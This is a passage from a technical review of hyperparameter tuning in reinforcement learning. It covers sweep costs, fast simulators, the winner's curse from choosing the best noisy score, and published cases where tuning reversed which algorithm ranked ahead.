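Fetterman and colleagues used CARBS, their cost-aware tuner, to tune 13 hyperparameters of plain PPO separately for each of the 16 Procgen games. They compared the tuned agents with PPO at the settings published by the benchmark's creators, and with versions of that agent whose networks were two and four times as wide. Three of the games were already solved. On the other 13, tuning greatly improved the score and in many cases solved the game.

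According to Imbue, the tuned PPO beat the best previous results on Procgen, including those of newer algorithms, by more than 16%. It also reached the baseline's score with a quarter of the training time, or with a quarter to two-thirds of the experience. The result suggests that researchers had credited new algorithms with gains that ordinary PPO could have reached with better settings.

These results come from the developers themselves, and the savings in training time apply only to the final agent. They leave out the search, which trained many agents on each game to produce that one. The search could still save time overall for someone who will train hundreds of agents on Bigfish with the same settings, but someone who needs only one good Bigfish agent would have to run the whole search to get it.

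PufferAI reports that the default settings in version 3.0 of its library solve most of the easier environments that used to need their own sweeps. The new trainer also immediately solves some problems that version 2.0 could not solve in a 200-run sweep.

The developers still tuned heavily to reach those defaults, running tens of thousands of experiments with Protein during development. Switching to the Muon optimiser made little difference until they ran full sweeps with it. The release also changed the advantage estimates, the learning-rate schedule and how PPO selects training data, so no one can say how much of the improvement came from the hyperparameters.

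### Comparing tuners on a wider set of tasks

Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues (2024) made a larger comparison in *ARLBench*, a benchmark for tuners. Eimer and Lindauer co-wrote it, so it is not an independent check on their earlier study. The team wrote fast versions of PPO, DQN and SAC and trained them on up to 21 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and grid worlds. For every pair of algorithm and environment, they ran 256 configurations with ten seeds each.

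They then tested random search, PBT, the model-based tuner SMAC, and SMAC combined with Hyperband. Each had a budget of 32 full training runs, with three seeds per configuration. None of the four clearly beat the others on PPO. Random search did especially well on SAC. The two versions of SMAC had the best average because they performed best on DQN.

SMAC usually beats random search in ordinary supervised learning but often doesn't here, and Becktepe and colleagues suggest a reason. On CartPole, a simple balancing task, DQN configurations with high returns are next to ones that almost fail, even when averaged over ten seeds. A model that assumes similar configurations get similar scores can't learn much there. Becktepe and colleagues conclude that standard tuning packages will not be enough for all reinforcement learning tasks, which is a different message from the blog post's title. The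 2023 study found mostly smooth changes in score, and ARLBench contains both smooth and rough cases, so whether standard packages are enough seems to depend on the algorithm and the task.

If the tuners perform about equally on PPO, random search has the advantage that other teams can repeat it exactly. The evidence favoring DEHB comes from the six harder tasks, where random search fell far behind. ARLBench included neither DEHB nor a hand-tuned configuration in this comparison.

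People who build tuners ran all of these tests. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work to an outside view. It used random search and TPE to tune ten algorithms for offline learning, in which an agent learns from recorded data and doesn't act in the environment during training. The tuned agents clearly outperformed agents trained with the settings from the original papers. However, each algorithm got about 200 trials per data set, while the published settings got no new search. Offline learning also avoids one source of noise in PPO, because the agent doesn't generate its own training data.

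### The cost of a sweep

The amount of experience a study needs is a simple product:

$$\text{total steps} = A \times C \times S \times E \times T$$

Here *A* is the number of algorithms, *C* the number of configurations of each, *S* the number of seeds, *E* the number of environments and *T* the number of timesteps per run. Dividing the total by the training speed gives the time on one machine.

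Adkins and colleagues measured how sensitive PPO variants are to their hyperparameters, which is one of the most demanding uses of a sweep. They trained 7 variants with 625 configurations each, using 200 seeds in 5 Brax environments:

$$7 \times 625 \times 200 \times 5 = 4{,}375{,}000 \text{ runs}$$

Each run lasted 3 million timesteps, for a total of about 13 trillion. Together the runs took about 4.5 GPU-years, or roughly 92,000 timesteps per second on each GPU.

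Because the factors multiply, changing any one of them scales the total compute time. With 10 seeds instead of 200, the study would have taken less than three months on one GPU, but the averages would have been much noisier. The 625 configurations come from a grid of five values for each of four hyperparameters, so adding a fifth hyperparameter with five values would have raised the total to more than 22 GPU-years.

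An ordinary paper needs far less compute. It might compare two algorithms, testing 25 configurations of each in five environments with five seeds and a million timesteps per run. That is 1,250 runs and 1.25 billion steps, which take about two weeks at 1,000 steps per second.

Cost per run matters as much as the number of runs, as three large studies show:

| Study | Training runs | GPU-hours | Time per run |
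|---|---|---|---|
| Adkins and colleagues | 4,375,000 | about 39,000 | about half a minute |
| Becktepe and colleagues | about 107,500 | 32,588 | about 18 minutes |
| Omi and colleagues | 162,864 | nearly 1,000,000 | about 6 hours |

The studies used different hardware, so the last column is only a rough guide. Omi and colleagues used about 25 times as much compute as Adkins and colleagues but trained 27 times fewer agents. Some of their algorithms are large generative models that predict whole sequences of actions and take much longer to train than PPO's small networks.

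One million GPU-hours is about 114 years on a single GPU. A university group with eight GPUs would need 14 years, and a company with a thousand would need about six weeks. The university group could have finished the Adkins study in less than seven months.

Few researchers tune at anything like this scale. In the informal 2022 survey that Imbue cites, about three quarters of respondents tuned five or fewer hyperparameters, and nearly half tuned by hand. Most of the others used grid or random search.

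### What fast simulators changed

For a long time, the simulator was the slowest part of training. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) reports that standard libraries train on Atari at hundreds to thousands of steps per second and keep a modern graphics card only 5 to 20% busy. An accurate comparison of methods often takes hundreds or thousands of experiments, which is impractical at that speed without the resources of a large company.

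Two changes have sped up training. Brax and similar simulators run the physics on the graphics card alongside the network, so thousands of simulated robots can train in parallel. PufferLib instead rewrote its environments in C, and they now run at more than a million steps per second on a single processor core. With version 2.0, agents trained on them at 300,000 to 1.2 million steps per second on one consumer graphics card. At a million steps per second, the example paper's 1,250 runs would take 21 minutes instead of two weeks. With version 3.0, training an agent to solve Breakout takes 20 to 30 seconds.

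The 13 trillion steps of Adkins and colleagues would have taken more than 400 years at 1,000 steps per second.

ARLBench reduces the compute needed to test a tuner by using faster implementations and fewer environments. Testing one tuner with a budget of 32 runs and ten seeds, on all environments and with Stable-Baselines3, would take 8,163 GPU-hours. The faster implementations cut PPO's share of that time by a factor of 3.6. Becktepe and colleagues also found that five environments are enough to predict a PPO configuration's average rank across all 21, with a correlation of 0.95. With both changes, the test takes 937 GPU-hours, or 39 days on one GPU, so a small group can test one tuner but probably not ten.

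The gains apply only where someone has written a fast simulator. Suarez measured Atari Breakout at 1,200 steps per second on one core and Crafter, a survival game, at 320. PufferLib can train on Atari at up to 30,000 steps per second by running many copies at once, which is 30 times faster than the CleanRL library but far slower than PufferLib's own games. Real-world robots can't be sped up. A researcher who switches to a fast environment to run a proper sweep may therefore get well-tuned results on a simpler task.

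Shared results can also save compute. HPO-RL-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, is a table of finished runs, so a tuner can look up a configuration's score instead of training an agent. Testing a tuner this way takes almost no compute, but the table covers at most three hyperparameters. Becktepe and colleagues published their runs for 10 to 13 hyperparameters, and Omi and colleagues released every trained policy with its score and settings. Someone without a cluster can start from these configurations, though only for the tasks and algorithms they cover.

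### Training language models, where one run takes days

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes answers like the ones that passed more likely. Many of these methods build on GRPO, a variant of PPO that has no value network. GRPO scores each answer against other answers to the same question and keeps PPO's clipping. These methods have at least as many hyperparameters as PPO, and a single run can use as much compute as an entire sweep on simulated robots.

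In *AdaKP*, Meng, Zhao and Run (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on competition mathematics, using a method that chooses which hints to put in each prompt. Their main run could take up to 13 days on eight Nvidia H800 cards, or about 2,500 GPU-hours. That is more than two and a half times what ARLBench needs to test a tuner with 4,480 training runs.

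They ran 17 training configurations: the main run, five runs to test the components of the method, and 11 to test its hyperparameters. The 11 runs varied five hyperparameters of the hint selector, one at a time, around a default. A full grid of the same values would have had 324 configurations and, at 13 days each, would have occupied the eight cards for more than 11 years. The sweep left out the learning rate and the clip range, which matter a lot in PPO.

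All 17 runs used the same random seed, so the sweep can't show whether a value scored higher because it was better or by chance. Running five seeds per value, the usual remedy, would have taken 55 runs instead of 11. For the main baseline, Meng and colleagues used a released model's published scores rather than retraining it.

They did find one way to save compute. Their method ranks hints by how much each one reduces the model's uncertainty, which is quick to measure. Before any training, they checked on a sample of problems whether this ranking agreed with a much slower test that removes hints one by one. They would go ahead with training only if the correlation was above 0.6, and it was 0.68. This kind of check can rule out a bad design with a tiny fraction of the compute a training run needs, but it can't choose a learning rate.

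Other researchers shorten the runs. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes how GRPO distributes credit between answers and between the words within an answer, and tests the change on a model that reasons about images. The sensitivity study has 14 runs that change one factor at a time, each continuing training from a late point for only 40 steps on two GPUs. The researchers call the study a check on stability and say they did not use it to select a configuration.

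That restraint is justified. Training a nearly finished model for forty more steps can show that a setting makes training collapse, but it gives little evidence about whether a setting would have changed the first thousand steps. Short runs at the start of training instead favour whichever settings learn fastest, a weakness also seen in Hyperband.

The method took its main hyperparameters from the earlier RLSD, and the scores for competing methods came from the RLSD paper. It beat all of them on three of five benchmarks. On WeMath, a visual mathematics benchmark, it scored 45.6%, while plain GRPO scored 56.6%. The inherited settings may be wrong for the new method, or the method itself may be worse on such problems. Finding out which would require a sweep of full-length runs for both methods.

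## Why the best score in a sweep is too high

A sweep ends when a researcher or a tuner picks the configuration with the highest score. Each score depends partly on the configuration and partly on the seeds, so the winner is usually a fairly good configuration that also had lucky seeds. That luck doesn't carry over to new seeds, so the winner's score tends to drop when it is retrained. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse. It probably explains why random search did worse on Ant with 64 runs than with 16 in the experiments of Eimer and colleagues.

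### How much luck adds to the winning score

The bias is easiest to calculate when there is nothing to find. Suppose all configurations are equally good, and single runs vary around the same average with a standard deviation of 100 points. A three-seed average then has a standard deviation of 100/√3, or about 58. The best of several such averages will lie above the true value, on average by

$$\text{excess} = m_n \cdot \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}$$

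Here σ is the standard deviation of a single run, *k* is the number of seeds per trial, and $m_n$ is the average maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 trials, 1.97 for 25 and 2.51 for 100.

| Seeds per trial | Excess with 10 trials | With 25 trials | With 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 197 | 251 |
| 3 | 89 | 113 | 145 |
| 10 | 49 | 62 | 79 |
| 30 | 28 | 36 | 46 |

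If two methods are equally good, but the new one gets 100 trials with three seeds each and the baseline gets 10, the new one will appear about 56 points better. Patterson and colleagues point out that the bias can also hurt the researcher, because a useful new idea may fail to beat a baseline whose score is inflated.

A standard deviation of 100 is realistic. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN 250 times with one configuration on Cartpole. About 70% of the runs scored around 20 and the other 30% around 250, for an average of 89 and a standard deviation of about 105. Suppose ten configurations all behave like this and each is run with three seeds. There is a 91% chance that at least one has two or more runs around 250, which puts its average at 173 or higher. On average, the winner scores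 185, more than twice its true average of 89.

In a real sweep, some configurations are better than others, so the winner's lead is partly genuine. Suppose the true averages of 100 configurations also have a standard deviation of 100, and each configuration gets three seeds. The winner then scores about 290 points above the average configuration, but its true performance is about 217 points above average, so the reported score is more than 70 points too high. The best configuration in the sweep has a true performance 251 points above average, so the chosen one is also 34 points worse than the best.

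Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied both errors in published tuning data from supervised learning, where models learn from labelled examples. They call it overtuning when a search replaces a good configuration with one that looks better but is worse. Among searches that at some point improved noticeably on their first configuration, about 60% showed no overtuning, but about 10% ended with a configuration worse than the first. Longer searches overtuned more often, though this effect levelled off, and more thorough validation reduced overtuning. In reinforcement learning, the closest equivalent of thorough validation is more seeds per trial.

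### Does the bias cancel if every method gets the same tuning?

In supervised learning, the ranking of models mostly holds when all their scores are inflated in the same way. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks, with eight kinds of model on each. They deliberately chose hyperparameters by the score on the test data, which inflates results in the same way as reporting scores on the tuning seeds. When they did this for one model at a time and tuned its rivals properly, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival. When they did it for all the models, only two changed places with a neighbour, and the top model stayed the same on every benchmark.

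The excess probably cancels less in reinforcement learning, because it grows with a method's noise and algorithms differ a lot in how much their runs vary. Suppose two methods have the same average performance, and each gets 30 trials with three seeds per trial. If single runs have a standard deviation of 100 for one method and 200 for the other, the excess is 118 points for the first and 236 for the second. The noisier method would appear to win by 118 points, even with identical budgets.

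### Scores on tuning seeds and on test seeds

Eimer and colleagues measured the drop in their ten-run searches with PPO on Acrobot and SAC on Pendulum. They scored each trial on 1, 3, 5 or 10 tuning seeds, then trained the chosen configurations on separate test seeds. Each cell in the table gives the cost on the tuning seeds, then on the test seeds (lower is better).

| Task | Tuning seeds | DEHB | Random search | PB2 |
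|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | 71 / 341 | 78 / 137 | 305 / 354 |
| Acrobot | 3 | 76 / 381 | 88 / 99 | 301 / 411 |
| Acrobot | 5 | 79 / 465 | 89 / 117 | 229 / 472 |
| Acrobot | 10 | 156 / 465 | 108 / 100 | 405 / 474 |
| Pendulum | 1 | 112 / 151 | 89 / 168 | 78 / 841 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 125 / 145 | 151 / 159 | 133 / 171 |
| Pendulum | 5 | 127 / 350 | 135 / 398 | 134 / 661 |
| Pendulum | 10 | 742 / 319 | 145 / 150 | 282 / 469 |

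With one tuning seed on Acrobot, DEHB had the lowest cost, 70.6, against 77.8 for random search. On the test seeds, random search did better, with a cost of 136.8 against 341.3 for DEHB. On Pendulum, PB2 had the lowest cost on its tuning seed and by far the highest on the test seeds.

The paper is inconsistent about two details of this experiment. The main text gives five test seeds, and the table's caption gives ten. The appendix lists ten, though only for the later experiments on Brax and Procgen. The table is supposed to cover the full search space, but its one-seed results for random search, 78 and 89, match those for tuning the learning rate alone. The full-space results elsewhere in the paper are 83 and 144. Neither problem changes the overall findings for DEHB and PB2.

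More tuning seeds did not reliably help. Eimer and colleagues conclude that scoring trials on many seeds makes the search harder, and that using more than three generally made test performance worse. The results for DEHB and PB2 fit this conclusion, but random search did about as well with ten seeds as with three on both tasks. Random search did poorly with five seeds on Pendulum, but the standard deviation was 485, so a few failed searches probably explain that result. In the appendix, Eimer and colleagues still recommend at least five tuning seeds.

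Lucky seeds can't fully explain DEHB's results on Acrobot. An episode lasts at most 500 steps and each step adds one to the cost, so a test cost of 465 means that nearly every agent failed. With ten tuning seeds, the same configurations averaged 156 during tuning, which requires most of the ten runs to succeed. A configuration that almost always fails would practically never succeed that often by chance. The tuning and test runs probably differed in some other way, which the paper doesn't identify.

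The larger experiments on Brax and Procgen are more consistent with selection bias. With a budget of 16 runs, the test score was below the tuning score in 9 of 18 combinations of tuner and task, which is what chance would give. With 64 runs, it was lower in 17 of 21. Random search's score on Ant fell from 6,344 in tuning to 669 in testing, and PB2's score on the Procgen game Bigfish fell from 10.5 to 2.1.

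Studies from late 2026 found smaller drops. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes a search in which a language model rewrites reinforcement learning algorithms and keeps the best program. When the winning programs were trained again, they scored below their selection scores on 7 of 9 tasks, by up to 0.071 on the search's fitness scale, and above them on the other two. Tests with only three seeds can also be unreliable. On MountainCar, each run of one program either solves the task at about −130 or fails at exactly −200. An early three-seed test happened to include two failures and averaged −178.6, while the average over ten seeds was −144.9. If one run in five fails, about 10% of three-seed tests will include at least two failures.

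*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compares two ways of searching for intrinsic rewards, which are extra reward signals that encourage an agent to explore. One is random search, and the other is CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that concentrates new candidates around earlier good ones. In the search, which used three seeds per task, the best CMA-ES candidate scored 0.707 and the best random candidate scored 0.610. On ten fresh seeds, all three CMA-ES finalists dropped, by 0.096 to 0.179, and all three random finalists improved, by 0.022 to 0.108. The final CMA-ES winner scored 0.596, and the final random search winner scored 0.632.

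The drops look like a winner's curse, but selection bias cannot explain why the random finalists improved. The paper suggests that the new seeds may have differed from the old ones, and that the assignment of runs to processors added noise.

### Wrong rankings in 10,000 simulated papers

Patterson and colleagues used their large data set to measure how often noisy tuning produces a wrong ranking. They compared DQN, a DQN variant with a different loss function, and two older algorithms without neural networks. They ran each algorithm's 48 or 72 configurations 250 times in each of six small environments, and treated the ranking from all 250 runs as the true one. Then they simulated 10,000 papers by drawing small samples from the data and tuning every algorithm separately for each environment, and counted the wrong rankings.

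| Runs per configuration | Acrobot | Cartpole | CliffWorld | LunarLander | MountainCar | PuddleWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 7% | 54% | 16% | 22% | 18% |
| 10 | 31% | 0% | 19% | 7% | 9% | 16% |
| 30 | 22% | 0% | 14% | 1% | 7% | 8% |
| 100 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A paper usually reports several environments, and its chance of ranking the algorithms correctly in all of them is lower than in any one of them. If the errors are independent, a paper would rank the four algorithms correctly in all six environments 12% of the time with three runs per configuration, and 57% of the time with 30. The test is strict, since it counts any swap as an error, even between two algorithms that are almost equal. Still, these are tiny tasks with few hyperparameters, and a typical deep reinforcement learning paper uses far fewer than 30 runs.

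The sweep with 10 runs per configuration takes about 2,200 hours on one processor core. At 100 runs, where the errors almost disappear, it would take about two and a half years. Patterson and colleagues propose getting stable conclusions from much less compute by choosing one configuration for all environments together.

### Training the winner again on fresh seeds

The standard remedy is to retrain the sweep's winner on new seeds and report only the new scores. *RLDISCOVER* does this. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a strict version for small tasks. It uses 200 Optuna trials, a seed offset of 100,000 to keep the tuning and evaluation seeds separate, and at least 1,000 seeds for the sweeps behind the reported results.

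The new scores are an unbiased estimate of the winner's performance, however many trials came before, unless the researcher uses them to choose again. Retraining three equally good finalists on ten seeds each and reporting the best mean score overstates performance by about 27 points on average if the standard deviation across seeds is 100. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* notes this bias in its own results, because it picked its winners by their scores on the fresh seeds.

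Patterson and colleagues describe two weaknesses of the two-stage method. It discards all the runs from the sweep, a problem Jordan and colleagues had pointed out in 2020, and it ignores the chance that the sweep picked the wrong configuration. In the example with 100 different configurations, the winner's true performance was 217 and the best configuration's was 251. With 100 fresh seeds, the 95% confidence interval around the winner's score would run from about 197 to 237. That interval is accurate for the chosen configuration, but it is too low and too narrow as an estimate of the best the algorithm can do.

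Every algorithm in the comparison also has to go through the two-stage method. Eimer and colleagues warn against reporting a new method's results on its tuning seeds and the baselines' results on test seeds. In an experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, this one-sided comparison changed 18 of 40 positions.

### Estimating tuned performance by resampling

To capture the uncertainty in the choice itself, a researcher could repeat the whole sweep many times with new seeds and look at how much the result varies. For 25 configurations with ten runs each, 100 repetitions would take 25,000 runs. Patterson and colleagues propose a way to approximate this from the 250 runs of a single sweep:

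1. For each configuration, draw ten of its ten runs at random with replacement, so that some runs appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Average the drawn runs for each configuration.
3. Record the highest average as one estimate of tuned performance.
4. Repeat the draw many times, and report the mean and spread of the estimates.

The spread of the redrawn maxima is useful because it includes the uncertainty about which configuration is best. Their mean is still too high, because each is again the maximum of noisy averages. Redrawing also adds noise, since the drawn runs vary around a sample that was already noisy. For ten equally good configurations with ten runs each, the best score in the original sweep is 49 points too high, and the mean of the redrawn maxima is about 67 points too high.

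A small change to step 3 would fix this. The researcher could pick the winner using the drawn runs, then record its average over the runs the draw missed, which played no part in the choice. With ten runs per configuration, a draw misses three or four runs on average.

In their study of offline learning, Omi and colleagues scored an algorithm on each data set by the average of its best 25% of configurations, which also avoids relying on a single winner. For continuous-control tasks, such as robot movement, they compared the resulting ranking with one from separate runs on new seeds, using configurations at the 95th percentile of each sweep. The two rankings agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.83 on two measures, where 1 means an identical order.

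### More configurations or more repetitions?

A fixed number of runs can cover many configurations with one seed each, or fewer configurations with several seeds each. Hertel, Baldi and Gillen (2020), in *Quantity vs. Quality*, compared the two approaches by tuning PPO on Cartpole and Pendulum. They trained the winning configuration from each search 20 more times and averaged the results over 40 searches on Cartpole and 15 on Pendulum. The table gives the mean return (higher is better).

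| Tuner | Cartpole, 25 runs | Cartpole, 100 runs | Pendulum, 25 runs | Pendulum, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, 1 seed | 112 | 139 | −482 | −449 |
| Random search, 3 seeds | 86 | 123 | −546 | −490 |
| Random search, 5 seeds | 70 | 106 | −694 | −445 |
| Expected improvement, 1 seed | 137 | 149 | −497 | −468 |
| Expected improvement, 3 seeds | 94 | 152 | −553 | −437 |
| Noise-aware expected improvement | 150 | 158 | −475 | −387 |

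With 25 runs, trying more configurations was better than repeating them with more seeds in every case. With 100 runs, the evidence is mixed. Random search with five seeds matched the one-seed version on Pendulum, and the model-based tuner did slightly better with three seeds on both tasks. Hertel and colleagues conclude that repetitions don't help. Their results support this well for small budgets but less well for larger ones. The Cartpole search space also favoured trying many configurations, because γ was sampled evenly between 0 and 1 and five random configurations had only a 23% chance of including one with γ above 0.95.

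The simple model from the start of the section gives a similar pattern. The table below assumes random search and a standard deviation of 100 both between configurations and between runs. Scores are in points above the average configuration.

| Runs | Configurations × seeds | Winner's score in the sweep | Winner's true performance | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 × 1 | 278 | 139 | 139 |
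| 25 | 5 × 5 | 127 | 106 | 21 |
| 100 | 100 × 1 | 355 | 177 | 177 |
| 100 | 20 × 5 | 205 | 170 | 34 |
| 100 | 10 × 10 | 161 | 147 | 15 |

With a budget of 100 runs, testing each configuration on one seed or on five leads to almost equally good choices, but the best score overstates the chosen configuration's average performance by five times as much with one seed. Researchers who will retrain the winner on fresh seeds can therefore spend most of the budget on trying more configurations, while those who report scores straight from the sweep need several seeds per configuration.

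Omi and colleagues' data suggest that repeating runs with different seeds is most useful late in a search. In 92% of their 731 pairs of algorithm and data set, scores varied more between configurations than between seeds, so early trials mostly separate good configurations from bad ones. Among the best 25% of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so the final choice depends heavily on luck.

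Hertel and colleagues' best tuner uses its model to account for noise instead of repeating runs. With standard expected improvement, one lucky score can keep the search near a mediocre configuration. The noise-aware version averages over the possible true values behind the earlier scores. At the end, it picks the configuration with the best predicted score, not the best observed one.

### What hand tuning hides

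A person who tries settings by hand and keeps the best curve is also taking the maximum of noisy scores. Hand tuning often uses one or two seeds per setting, which makes the overestimate large. Stopping as soon as a curve looks good increases it further, because a lucky run is more likely to end the search than an unlucky one.

An automatic tuner logs its trials, but people who tune by hand usually don't count theirs. The uncounted trials include runs stopped early and settings tried twice because the first run seemed unlucky. With three seeds per setting and a standard deviation of 100, the best score could be too high by 89 points or by 145, depending on how many settings were tried, and a reader can't tell which.

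Rerunning the chosen settings on fresh seeds corrects the final score even when nobody counted the trials, so it works as well after hand tuning as after an automatic search. It doesn't show how much tuning each method received. Values based on knowledge of the task, such as a γ set from the length of the game by PufferAI's rule, add no bias, because nobody picked them by their scores.

Copying a published score can also introduce this bias, because the score may already be too high. Training the published configuration on new seeds gives a score that doesn't depend on luck in the original runs.

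## How tuning changes which algorithm comes out ahead

Evaluating a chosen configuration on fresh random seeds gives an unbiased score for it, but doesn't show whether the losing algorithm would have won after a longer or better search. Since 2017, several teams have tested this by changing the configurations in a comparison and checking whether the algorithms' ranking changed.

### Early tests on robot tasks

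Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) noticed in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* that papers reported very different scores for the same baselines. For Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, the best average return on HalfCheetah was 2,889 in one paper, 4,734 in another and 4,855 in an evaluation of the original code. Training length doesn't explain the differences, because the run that reached 4,855 used fewer than half as many episodes as the one that reached 4,734.

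They then trained TRPO and DDPG on HalfCheetah and on Hopper, a one-legged robot. DDPG learns from stored experience, as SAC does, but its policy always picks the same action in a given state. They changed one hyperparameter at a time and averaged five runs per setting. On HalfCheetah, a policy network with layers of 400 and 300 units clearly beat two smaller networks for both algorithms. Two papers that used these algorithms as baselines had chosen a different network. Earlier papers had also recommended multiplying DDPG's rewards by 0.1, but unscaled rewards gave much higher returns on HalfCheetah. A new method that beat these baselines may have done so partly because of the baselines' settings.

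Islam and colleagues also ran TRPO ten times with its best settings and split the runs into two groups of five. On HalfCheetah, the two groups' average learning curves differed significantly, so a comparison based on five runs per algorithm could show a difference between two algorithms that perform equally well. One of the codebases they used contained a routine that searched for the best random seed.

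Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, extended the tests to PPO and to several public implementations of each older algorithm. They trained for two million timesteps with five seeds per setting. The table shows the average final return for two policy network sizes.

| Algorithm and code | Hopper, 64 and 64 units | Hopper, 400 and 300 | HalfCheetah, 64 and 64 | HalfCheetah, 400 and 300 |
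|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, OpenAI Baselines | 2,790 | 61 | 2,201 | −1,180 |
| TRPO, original code | 2,674 | 2,980 | 1,939 | 1,791 |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 2,909 | 205 | −155 |
| TRPO, rllab | 1,303 | 1,243 | 834 | 738 |

With the small network, PPO scored slightly above the original TRPO code on both tasks. With the large network, TRPO scored thousands of points higher because PPO failed completely. The size of PPO's lead also depended on which TRPO code it was compared with. On HalfCheetah with the small network, PPO scored more than ten times as much as TRPO from OpenAI Baselines, but only 14% more than the original TRPO code.

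Henderson and colleagues found a likely reason for PPO's failure. With the large network, each update changed the policy about 34 times as much, on average, as with the small one. A lower learning rate or a narrower clip range might have compensated for this, but the researchers changed one setting at a time and kept the rest at their defaults. The result shows that PPO's default settings don't suit a large network, but not whether PPO could work with one if those settings were tuned.

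The two studies also differ on the best network for TRPO. The large network was clearly best on HalfCheetah in the experiments by Islam and colleagues, but in the table above it scored lower than the small one in all three versions of the code. Islam's team used a different activation function and trained for much longer, so the best network probably depends on those choices.

### How much of PPO's lead came from its code

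Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues asked why PPO had beaten TRPO. They looked at four details of PPO's code: a limit on changes to the value function, reward scaling, how the network's weights are initialized, and a learning rate that falls during training. They trained PPO with each combination of these details on or off, and tuned the learning rate for each. They also trained PPO without the details and TRPO with them.

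Without the extra implementation details, PPO scored about as well as ordinary TRPO. Adding those details to TRPO brought its score to about PPO's level. The details affected the score more than the clipped objective that distinguishes PPO from TRPO. A comparison of the two published programs would have shown a real, repeatable lead for PPO, but it would have been wrong to attribute that lead mainly to the clipped objective.

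Andrychowicz and colleagues trained 250,000 agents and found, in Omi and colleagues' summary, that low-level choices such as the starting weights of the policy network and the rescaling of observations can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Most of these choices can be used with any policy-gradient method. If a new algorithm comes with a good set of them and the baseline doesn't, the comparison mostly measures the difference in implementation.

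### Baselines that lost until someone tuned them

The clearest case of a reversed ranking comes from Atari, and Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) recount it in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*. In 2019, Kaiser and colleagues introduced SiMPLe, a method meant to learn from little experience, and proposed a benchmark of 26 games in which the agent gets only 100,000 actions per game. SiMPLe beat Rainbow, the leading extension of DQN at the time.

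Rainbow's hyperparameters were tuned on a benchmark that allows 200 million frames per game. An agent usually takes one action every four frames, so this is 50 million actions, 500 times as many as the new benchmark allows. Van Hasselt and colleagues re-tuned the hyperparameters for the smaller budget without changing the algorithm, and the resulting agent, Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER), beat SiMPLe.

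Two of the changes show why the old settings had failed. Rainbow updates its network once every four actions, or about 25,000 times in 100,000 actions, while DER updates after every action, or about 100,000 times. DER also learns from the rewards of the next 10 steps instead of the next 3, which spreads information about a reward faster.

Patterson and colleagues give a smaller example on Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft. With default settings borrowed from elsewhere, DQN looks far worse than a rival algorithm, but it no longer does once they tune it for the task. Running the default settings with more seeds would only have measured a badly configured DQN more precisely.

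### Scores as a function of the tuning budget

In these cases, the winner changed when an untuned baseline got some tuning. It can also change as both algorithms get more trials. To show this, *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed plotting the expected score of the best configuration found against the number of random trials.

The calculation needs only one random search. Suppose it tried *N* configurations, and sort their scores from the lowest, $v_1$, to the highest, $v_N$. If *n* trials are independent draws from these configurations, the best of them scores $v_i$ or less only if all *n* do, which has a probability of $(i/N)^n$. The expected best score is therefore

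$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right]$$

Suppose a random configuration of method A is equally likely to score 0.2, 0.4 or 0.9, and one of method B is equally likely to score 0.6, 0.65 or 0.7. With two trials, A's best score is 0.9 with probability 5/9, 0.4 with probability 3/9 and 0.2 with probability 1/9, for an average of 0.66.

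| Trials | Method A | Method B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | B |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.67 | B |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.68 | A |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.70 | A |

Both rankings are valid, because B is the better choice with a budget of one run and A is better with a budget of ten. A paper that reports results at only one budget shows only one of these rankings.

Unequal tuning budgets can put either algorithm ahead. If A's inventors give A three trials and B one, A leads 0.74 to 0.65. If B's inventors do the reverse, B leads 0.68 to 0.50.

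The formula treats each score as exact. With only a few seeds per configuration, the best observed score tends to be too high, especially for a noisier algorithm, so that algorithm's curve rises too steeply. Researchers need more seeds per configuration, or new runs of the best configurations, before they rely on the point where two curves cross.

### JumpStart: 200 trials for every algorithm

The JumpStart study by Omi and colleagues, published in September 2026, is the largest test of how tuning affects a ranking. It covers offline learning from fixed data sets, so its numbers don't apply directly to PPO. The team trained 162,864 policies on 114 data sets, half for continuous control, such as moving a robot, and half for Atari games. They ran five algorithms on all the data sets and five more on only the continuous ones, with about 200 trials per algorithm on each data set.

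They also ran five of the algorithms on the continuous-control data with the original authors' code and recommended settings, and compared these runs with the tuned ones on 49 data sets. Two of the algorithms, BCQ and IQL, changed places. With the recommended settings, BCQ, which considers only actions similar to those in the data, was ahead of IQL, which learns without ever estimating the value of an action missing from the data. After tuning, IQL was ahead on both of the study's measures, the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) and the optimality gap (the average shortfall from the score of the policy that produced the data).

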